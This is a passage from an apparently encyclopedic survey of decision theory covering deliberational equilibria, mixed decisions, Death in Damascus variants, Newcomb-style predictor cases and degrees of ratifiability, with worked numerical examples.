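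### Decisions as credences

Arntzenius requires a rational agent's credences to be in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. In the causal version, which he favours, her updating rule must also seek the good as measured by causal utility. Johnny meets the requirement if he ends with a credence of 10/99 in pushing. He is then indifferent between the acts, so he has nothing to regret.

Arntzenius calls this a mixed decision, by which he means just that someone has particular credences about their own acts at the end of rational deliberation. He does not mean that Johnny tosses a weighted coin. People seldom have a chance device that can make a decision for them, and someone who did have one would face a different problem, with a separate pure option for every setting of the device.

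On this view, decision theory no longer assesses acts, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least". It specifies how confident Johnny should be that he will push, but not whether pushing would be rational. Arntzenius is not entirely convinced that this view is right, and he is unhappy about having to use mixed decisions at all. He accepts them because they solve the problem of instability and connect decision theory with game theory.

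They also allow him to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof assumes that there are finitely many acts and states and that the updating rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the starting credences produce only small changes in the results. The possible sets of credences form a finite-dimensional space that is closed, bounded and convex (the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it). By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous function from such a space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so the updating rule has an equilibrium. With two acts and fixed conditional credences, a graph of Johnny's new credence in pushing against his old one illustrates this. The curve runs unbroken from the left side of the unit square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the new and old credences are equal.

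Without continuity there may be no such point. In Arntzenius's example, a perfect predictor pays the agent only if her final credences in her acts are not all 0 or 1. He replies that the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, in which case no physical system could respond so abruptly to her credences.

Brouwer's theorem does not show that anyone will reach the equilibrium, as the rash man in Damascus illustrates. Arntzenius can accept this because he treats the process as a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist. An ideally rational agent would never have the wrong credences, so he requires her to be in equilibrium all along.

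### The Nice Demon

Some problems have several equilibria. Skyrms describes a nice demon who has predicted which of two acts an agent will choose and has arranged to reward her if the prediction is right.

| | Act 1 predicted | Act 2 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

She is certain that the demon is right, and starts with a credence of 0.9 that she will do act 1. U(act 1) is then 0.9 and U(act 2) is 0.2. The utility of the status quo is 0.83, which is less than U(act 1), so her credence in act 1 rises towards 1. If she had started evenly divided, the utilities would have been 0.5 and 1, and she would have moved towards act 2. The acts tie at a credence of 2/3 in act 1. This is also an equilibrium, but any small change in her credence leads her further away from it. Two agents with the same values, rule and opinion of the demon can therefore reach opposite decisions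 if they start with different credences about what they will do.

Arntzenius considers this unfortunate for an ideally rational agent, and adds a requirement that she be in an equilibrium with the highest utility. Here that equilibrium is certainty of act 2, which has a utility of 2. In the game of three shells, the requirement selects the mixture worth $73.33 over the shell with ten cents, and Skyrms's process also reaches that mixture from almost any starting point. In the Nice Demon case, the requirement rules out the equilibrium that the process reaches for every agent who begins more than two-thirds confident of act 1.

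The added requirement is hard to reconcile with causal decision theory. When an agent is certain of an act, its causal utility equals its evidential value, so ranking these two equilibria by utility means ranking the acts by V, as an evidential decision theorist would. According to causal decision theory, an agent who is 90% sure that the demon predicted act 1 should expect only 0.2 from act 2. Under the requirement, she must instead become certain that he predicted act 2, only because she would be better off if he had. In her defence, her opinion about the demon comes entirely from her opinion about herself, which she may feel free to revise. Schwarz observes that deliberators who jump straight to the best equilibrium generally do better than those who follow Skyrms's continuous process, but that the jump does not seem to be based on evidence, as the changes of belief in Skyrms's process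 are.

Skyrms used the case to argue against the hope, associated with Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, that evidential and causal values would agree by the time an agent had made up her mind. He proved that no coherent model of deliberation brings them together from every coherent starting point, if credences in the states conditional on acts change continuously. The agent in the case has zero credence that the demon is wrong. If deliberation could raise that credence, a bettor could get a bet from her for free that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, and later sell it back to her at a positive price. So her credence stays at zero, and V(act 1) and V(act 2) stay at 1 and 2. But if she becomes certain of act 1, the causal utilities are 1 and 0, and the two theories rank the acts in opposite orders. Skyrms allows that a defender of the hope might rule out starting credences like hers.

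Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, adds a second process, in which the agent learns more about her own attitudes and her acts therefore become less and less informative about the states. Huttegger shows that an evidential deliberator then takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, replies that this agreement with causal decision theory does not extend to Death in Damascus with unequal cities. Khan argues that the agent's starting point determines her decision there on a plausible version of the second process, and that other versions match the causal answer only if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds.

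### Deliberation in games

In a game, the other players' choices take the place of the states. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only her own. Skyrms showed that players are each at a deliberational equilibrium if and only if the corresponding mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, on these conditions:

- all players start with the same credences about what everyone will do, and treat the players' choices as independent of one another
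- each player's rule seeks the good
- each player updates by emulation, which means working through the others' calculations and adopting the results as her credences about their acts
- all of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Pacuit works through the start of an example. Ann and Bob each choose between two options and get nothing unless they match. Matching on the first gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, and matching on the second gives Ann 1 and Bob 2. At the start, both have credence 0.2 that Ann will choose the first option and 0.4 that Bob will. Ann's expected utilities are 0.8 for the first option and 0.6 for the second, so she leans towards the first. Bob's are 0.2 and 1.6, so he leans towards the second. With k at 10, the credences move to 0.213 and 0.379 after one round. If one continues the calculation, the credence that Bob will choose the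 first option drops below a third in the fourth round. From then on the second option is better for Ann too, and both players move towards it.

The shared starting point therefore determines which of several equilibria the players reach and ensures that they reach the same one. Arntzenius's requirement of the best equilibrium could not do this for Ann and Bob, because they disagree about which is best.

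Some initial credences can also lead players to an equilibrium that seems irrational. In an example of Harper's, player 1 can stop the game and take 0.6, or continue with L or R. If he continues, player 2 replies with l or r without seeing which he chose. L gives him 1 against l and 0 against r, while R gives him 0.8 against l and 0.2 against r. Player 2 does best by answering L with l and R with r. If all the options start out equally likely, L and R are each worth 0.5 to player 1, so he moves towards stopping. Harper argues that he should play L. Player 2 can work out that R makes no sense for him, since her best reply to it would leave him with 0.2. If she gets a turn, she should therefore infer that he chose L and answer l. Skyrms's process leaves out this reasoning because it starts from the players' initial credences, whether or not rational players would have them.

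Harper also shows that emulation differs from holding conditional credences fixed. In one of his games, the fixed conditional credence needed to produce two successive rounds of emulation would be 1.2, but no credence can exceed 1. So the result about Nash equilibrium concerns a different kind of updating from the one that takes Johnny to 10/99. The result also depends on who interacts with whom. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* extends the model to players who interact only locally, and finds that deliberation can then be drawn to equilibria that match no Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

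## Does reaching equilibrium tell the agent what to do?

At equilibrium, Johnny is indifferent between pushing the button and leaving it alone, but he still has to do one or the other.

Joyce argued in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) that any of the tied acts is permissible. He adds to the usual theory a requirement that an agent take account of all freely available relevant information before acting, including what she learns from her own calculations. In an unstable problem, those calculations stop giving her new information only at equilibrium, so she isn't in a good enough position to judge her options until then.

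Joyce's main example is a version of Egan's case about Mary, who may have the brain lesion that makes people shoot and miss. Shooting is worth −30 to her if she has the lesion and 10 if she does not. Refraining is worth 0. She begins with a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion, so

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Shooting looks slightly better. But if Mary knows that she tends to do what looks better, this result makes her more confident that she will shoot, and therefore more confident that she has the lesion. The change stops when her credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, where

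U(shoot) = 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0.

According to Joyce, she may now shoot or refrain, and she will regret either. Suppose her credence in the lesion is 0.9 given that she shoots and 0.1 given that she refrains. Shooting is worth −26 once she is sure she is shooting, so she wishes she had refrained, but it is worth 6 once she is sure she is refraining, so she wishes she had shot. Joyce does not count this foreseeable regret against either act.

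Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, points out that Joyce's reason for requiring equilibrium concerns belief, not regret. Johnny starts out only 1/90 confident that he will push, although pushing has the higher causal utility. If he also believes that he maximizes causal utility, his beliefs conflict. When no option is ratifiable, he can avoid this conflict only if the two acts have equal causal utility.

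### Acting before equilibrium

Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs no such addition. The rational act at any moment is the one with the highest U on the agent's credences at that moment. If Mary has to act while her credence in the lesion is 0.2, she should shoot. If she has to act after it has risen to 0.5, she should refrain, since shooting is then worth −10. Each answer is correct for her beliefs at the time, and at equilibrium the correct answer is that the two acts are tied.

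Armendt's account has an advantage when deliberation takes time that the agent could spend on something else. In a complicated problem, she may be unable to work out the equilibrium credences at all. On Armendt's account, once she recognizes the kind of problem she is in, she can foresee that deliberation would end in a tie, so she may "just pick". Joyce's requirement covers only information that she can get without giving anything up, so he would agree that she can act early if continuing would take too much time or effort. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over an agent who could continue without giving anything up but stops anyway. Armendt allows her to act on her current credences, while Joyce thinks she has neglected evidence.

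Both accounts make it permissible for Mary to shoot and for Johnny to push, and Egan and many others find that plainly wrong. Joyce suggests that the framing of the cases and an aversion to losses may explain the intuition. Armendt thinks that people who share it stop deliberating after one step, and sees no reason to stop there. They notice that Mary's leaning towards shooting indicates the lesion and conclude that she should refrain, but they don't go on to notice that her leaning towards refraining indicates good aim.

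That explains how someone could reach Egan's verdict by mistake, but it does not show that the verdict is mistaken. The two steps differ greatly in size. If Mary shoots, she expects to be 26 worse off than if she had refrained, and if she refrains, she expects to have missed a gain of 6. Someone could follow both steps of the deliberation and still prefer the smaller regret.

Arif Ahmed in 2012 and Ralph Wedgwood in 2013 objected that deliberation is supposed to settle on an option, but at this equilibrium it ends without one. Joyce can reply that the same is true of ordinary ties. A donkey between two equally good bales of hay has no reason to prefer either and should just start eating. But the bales remain equally good as the donkey moves towards one, whereas shooting becomes the worse option, by Mary's own estimate, as she moves towards it. She can carry out her choice only if she stops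 consulting her evidence after making it.

### What a state of indecision is worth

Arntzenius hoped to avoid regret by treating the equilibrium credences as Johnny's decision. Plommer argues that this rests on a miscalculation. Arntzenius, following Skyrms, takes the value of being undecided to be the status quo, a weighted average of the acts' expected utilities. Plommer denies that this average gives the right value when the act that results is evidence about the states.

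He compares it to a bet. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. You agree that if Tom is a cat, you will bet $100 that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you will bet $100 that Tim is a cat. Either bet on Tim would be fair by itself, so the average of their values is 0. But brothers are the same species, so you are certain to lose.

Johnny's indecision works in the same way. At equilibrium, where his credence in pushing is 10/99, the status quo is 0. But his credence that he will push and is a psychopath is 10/99 × 0.9, or 1/11, while his credence that he will push and is not one is only 1/99. What he actually expects from his present state is

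1/11 × (−100) + 1/99 × 10 = −9, approximately.

Plommer, who uses slightly different credences, gets about −4.3. In both versions, the agent would rather settle on either act than stay as he is.

The result is general. Let M be a mixture that gives act A a chance p and act B a chance 1 − p, and suppose that the act that results is just as good evidence about the states as it would be if the agent had chosen it directly. Then

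U(M | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(B | B)

U(A | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(A | B).

In an unstable problem with two acts, A and B, a mixed act M selects A with probability p and B otherwise. Since U(A | B) is greater than U(B | B), A is better than M, on the supposition of M, whenever p is less than 1. By the same reasoning, B is better than M whenever p is greater than 0, so no mixture is ratifiable.

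The proof does not apply to Harper's coin toss in Damascus, because Harper assumes that Death can foresee the toss but not its result. Plommer accepts that mixtures are ratifiable in such cases. His proof concerns cases where a predictor foresees what the agent will actually do, or where a condition like psychopathy is correlated with the act itself.

Arntzenius could answer that a mixed decision is a state of belief, not an option that Johnny selects. This protects the requirement that the acts tie, which Joyce's argument about belief supports anyway, but not the claim that Johnny has nothing to regret. Plommer agrees with Joyce that Johnny may push or not push, but rejects Joyce's further claim that he may adopt any mixture of the two. Since no option is ratifiable, Plommer concludes that rationality cannot require a ratifiable choice.

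### A coin that costs money

Ahmed published a new version of the Damascus problem, *Dicing with Death*, in 2014. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin for the man, for a small fee, and let it decide where he goes. Death can foresee whether the man will accept the offer, and where he will go if he refuses, but not how the coin will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, a dissertation defending causal decision theory, sets out Ahmed's figures. Survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the fee is a small amount d. If p is the man's credence that Death's book names Damascus, then

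U(stay) = 10 × (1 − p)

U(go) = 10 × p

U(toss) = 5 − d.

The first two always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin is never worth the fee. This holds at every value of p, so deliberation cannot change it. At equilibrium p is 0.5, each city is worth 5, and the man is certain that he will not pay. Yet nearly everyone who chooses a city for himself dies, so those who choose average about 0, while those who pay average 5 − d. Ahmed concludes that the man should pay and that causal decision theory is false.

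Lu replies that the man need not pay the merchant for a chance device, because if deliberation leaves him evenly divided, he has already become one, as Harper suggested. Lu also doubts that Death could foresee the result, since even a perfect simulation of the man's reasoning would only reach the tie. This doubt is reasonable if Death knows only the man's reasons. But something in the man's brain breaks the tie, and Death may be able to foresee it even if the man cannot.

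In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes four versions of the case by what Death can foresee. The figures are average results for a causal decision theorist who stays undecided until something breaks the tie, and for an evidential decision theorist.

| Death can foresee | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
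| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Causal decision theory does better in two versions and worse only in the one that Ahmed needs. In that version, Schwarz argues, indecision is not an equilibrium. A man who is undecided between the cities is sure to meet Death, so his state is worth 0, while each city considered separately is worth 5. This is the mistake about averages that Plommer identified. Being certain of tossing is not an equilibrium either, since going straight to Aleppo would then be worth 5 and save the fee. So no state is stable. Schwarz considers letting decision theory make no recommendation here, or adding a rule for choosing among unstable states. Such a rule would favour tossing, which is worth the most when each state is judged from within. He also notes that the intuition in favour of tossing depends on the fee being small. If the merchant demanded both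 of the man's arms, a man who was sure he would agree could reasonably wonder why he did not just go to Aleppo.

In 2018, Joyce defended an agent's refusal to pay to follow a coin toss. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains the defence with two vials, one of which holds poison. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has put the poison in the vial she expected the agent to choose, but she cannot predict the agent's coin. If the agent picks a vial herself, she has a 60% chance of dying. If she pays a small sum to follow the coin, the chance is 50%. Joyce holds that the agent should deliberate until she is evenly divided between the left and right vials, then pick one. Picking, in his sense, is not a rational process, so it does not respond to the evidence it produces.

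Joyce thinks people who want to pay for the coin have confused two decisions. In one, the agent chooses among left, right and the coin. Before she picks, each vial has a 50% chance of being the poisoned one, so the coin gains her nothing. In the other, she chooses now between the coin and picking a vial herself later. Refusing the coin would cause a later pick with a 60% chance of killing her, so under causal decision theory she should pay.

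Gallow finds the reply attractive but does not see why the two decisions should be treated differently. In both, the picking is still to come when rational deliberation ends, and it tends towards the poison. Joyce can insist that the agent's only options in the first decision are left and right, and that "picking" is not a third, but he needs picking to break the tie. Once the agent knows that her deliberation will give way to a process with a 60% chance of killing her, it is odd for her to ignore this, especially since she would pay to avoid the same process if it came a little later. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein take Ahmed's case as a reason to replace causal decision theory altogether.

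Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a case without the coin in which the predictor makes a profit. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% or greater chance of containing $3, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to him. Under causal decision theory, he should buy a box. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average.

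Equilibrium credences do not prevent the loss. If the seller's errors are symmetrical, the buyer ends up sure that she will buy a box, evenly divided between the two, and expecting a profit of at least 50 cents from either. She would make that profit if the seller could not foresee how she would break the tie, but his stated accuracy rules this out. Unlike the man in Damascus, she could avoid the danger completely by buying nothing.

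Jack Spencer and Ian Wells include a similarly safe option in a case called the Frustrater. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If a reliable predictor expected her to take a particular box, the other holds $100. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The causal utilities of the boxes always add up to 100, so at least one box is worth at least 50, and causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think she should take it.

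Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, attributes their judgment to risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's decision theory, in which a cautious agent gives less weight to her chances of the better outcomes. If the agent squares those chances, and has a credence of 0.5 that the predictor expected the envelope and 0.25 for each box, each box is worth only 31.25, so she takes the envelope. Solomon shows that this explanation also works for an agent who deliberates in steps. He grants that risk aversion does not make the envelope the only rational choice and cannot explain Ahmed's case. In that case, a man evenly divided between the cities has the same even chance of survival whether he picks a city or tosses the coin, and the coin toss carries a fee, so caution gives him no reason to prefer it.

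### Degrees of ratifiability

Gallow in 2020 and David Barnett in 2022 proposed judging unratifiable options by how far they fall short of being ratifiable. With two options, A's degree of ratifiability is U(A | A) − U(B | A), which is how much better than B the agent would expect A to do if she learned that she was doing A. On this proposal, she should choose the option with the higher degree. The cases already discussed give the following figures, assuming 90% reliable predictions in Newcomb's problem and Damascus.

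| Problem | Option | Degree | Option | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | 1,000 | One box | −1,000 |
| Psychopath button | Push | −89 | Do not push | −10 |
| Joyce's version of Mary | Shoot | −26 | Refrain | −6 |
| Damascus, with a bonus of 5 for staying | Stay | −75 | Go | −85 |

The proposal gives Egan the verdicts he wanted without recommending one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It also weighs the difference in size between Mary's two regrets, which Joyce and Armendt leave out. In Ahmed's case, suppose we compare the options in pairs and treat Death as practically infallible about unaided choices. Tossing then fails against either city only by the fee, d, while either city fails against tossing by 5 − d. So the man should pay a small fee but not one above 2.5, which fits Schwarz's observation about the price.

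But the approach does not always protect an agent from an expected loss. In a simpler sale, a single box costs $1 and holds $3 only if a 75% accurate seller predicted that the buyer would refuse it. Buying has an expected result of −$0.25, compared with $0 for refusing, so its degree is −0.25. If the buyer refuses, she expects that buying would have brought a profit of $1.25, so refusing has a degree of −1.25. Under this approach she should therefore buy, even though she loses 25 cents on average, because it compares regrets rather than expected results.

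In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (2023), Spencer objects that the theory of degrees of ratifiability violates the platitude that it is always rational to choose an option one knows to be the best. Suppose Skyrms's infallible Nice Demon pays the agent 1 for doing act 1 if it predicted act 1, and 2 for doing act 2 if it predicted act 2. Act 1 has a degree of ratifiability of 1 and act 2 has a degree of 2, so the theory requires act 2. But an agent who does act 1 knows that the demon predicted it and that act 2 would have brought her nothing. She knowingly chooses the best option, yet her choice is irrational according to the theory. A defender can answer that act 2 would have been a sign of a better situation, but causal decision theorists reject that sort of reason when it is offered for taking one box.

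This objection does not affect a theory that uses degrees only when no option is ratifiable. Gallow's argument in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* (2024) applies more widely. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle implies that if an agent would prefer A to B whether she learned that an event had happened or that it had not, she should prefer A before learning which. Gallow argues that no plausible theory with stable advice can satisfy this principle.

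Degrees of ratifiability show how the conflict arises. Suppose an agent faces an unstable choice between A and B, and does not know whether the stakes are low or high. If she learned that they were low, A would have a degree of −1 and B of −2. If she learned that they were high, A would have −10 and B −11. She would choose A either way. But suppose that choosing A is 90% reliable evidence of high stakes, and choosing B is 90% reliable evidence of low stakes. Without learning the stakes, she calculates

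degree of A = 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−10) = −9.1

degree of B = 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−11) = −2.9,

and chooses B. Her choice has no influence on the stakes, so she has let a sign of low stakes count in B's favour.

Rhys Borchert and Spencer also argued in 2024 that removing instability puts pressure on the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such pressure could arise, for example, from restricting the sure-thing principle. A defender of stable advice might limit the principle to events about which the agent's choice gives her no evidence, which would permit B in the example. But many people take both boxes because they would do so whether they learned that the million was there or that it was not. The restricted principle doesn't support that argument, because the choice of boxes is evidence about the million.
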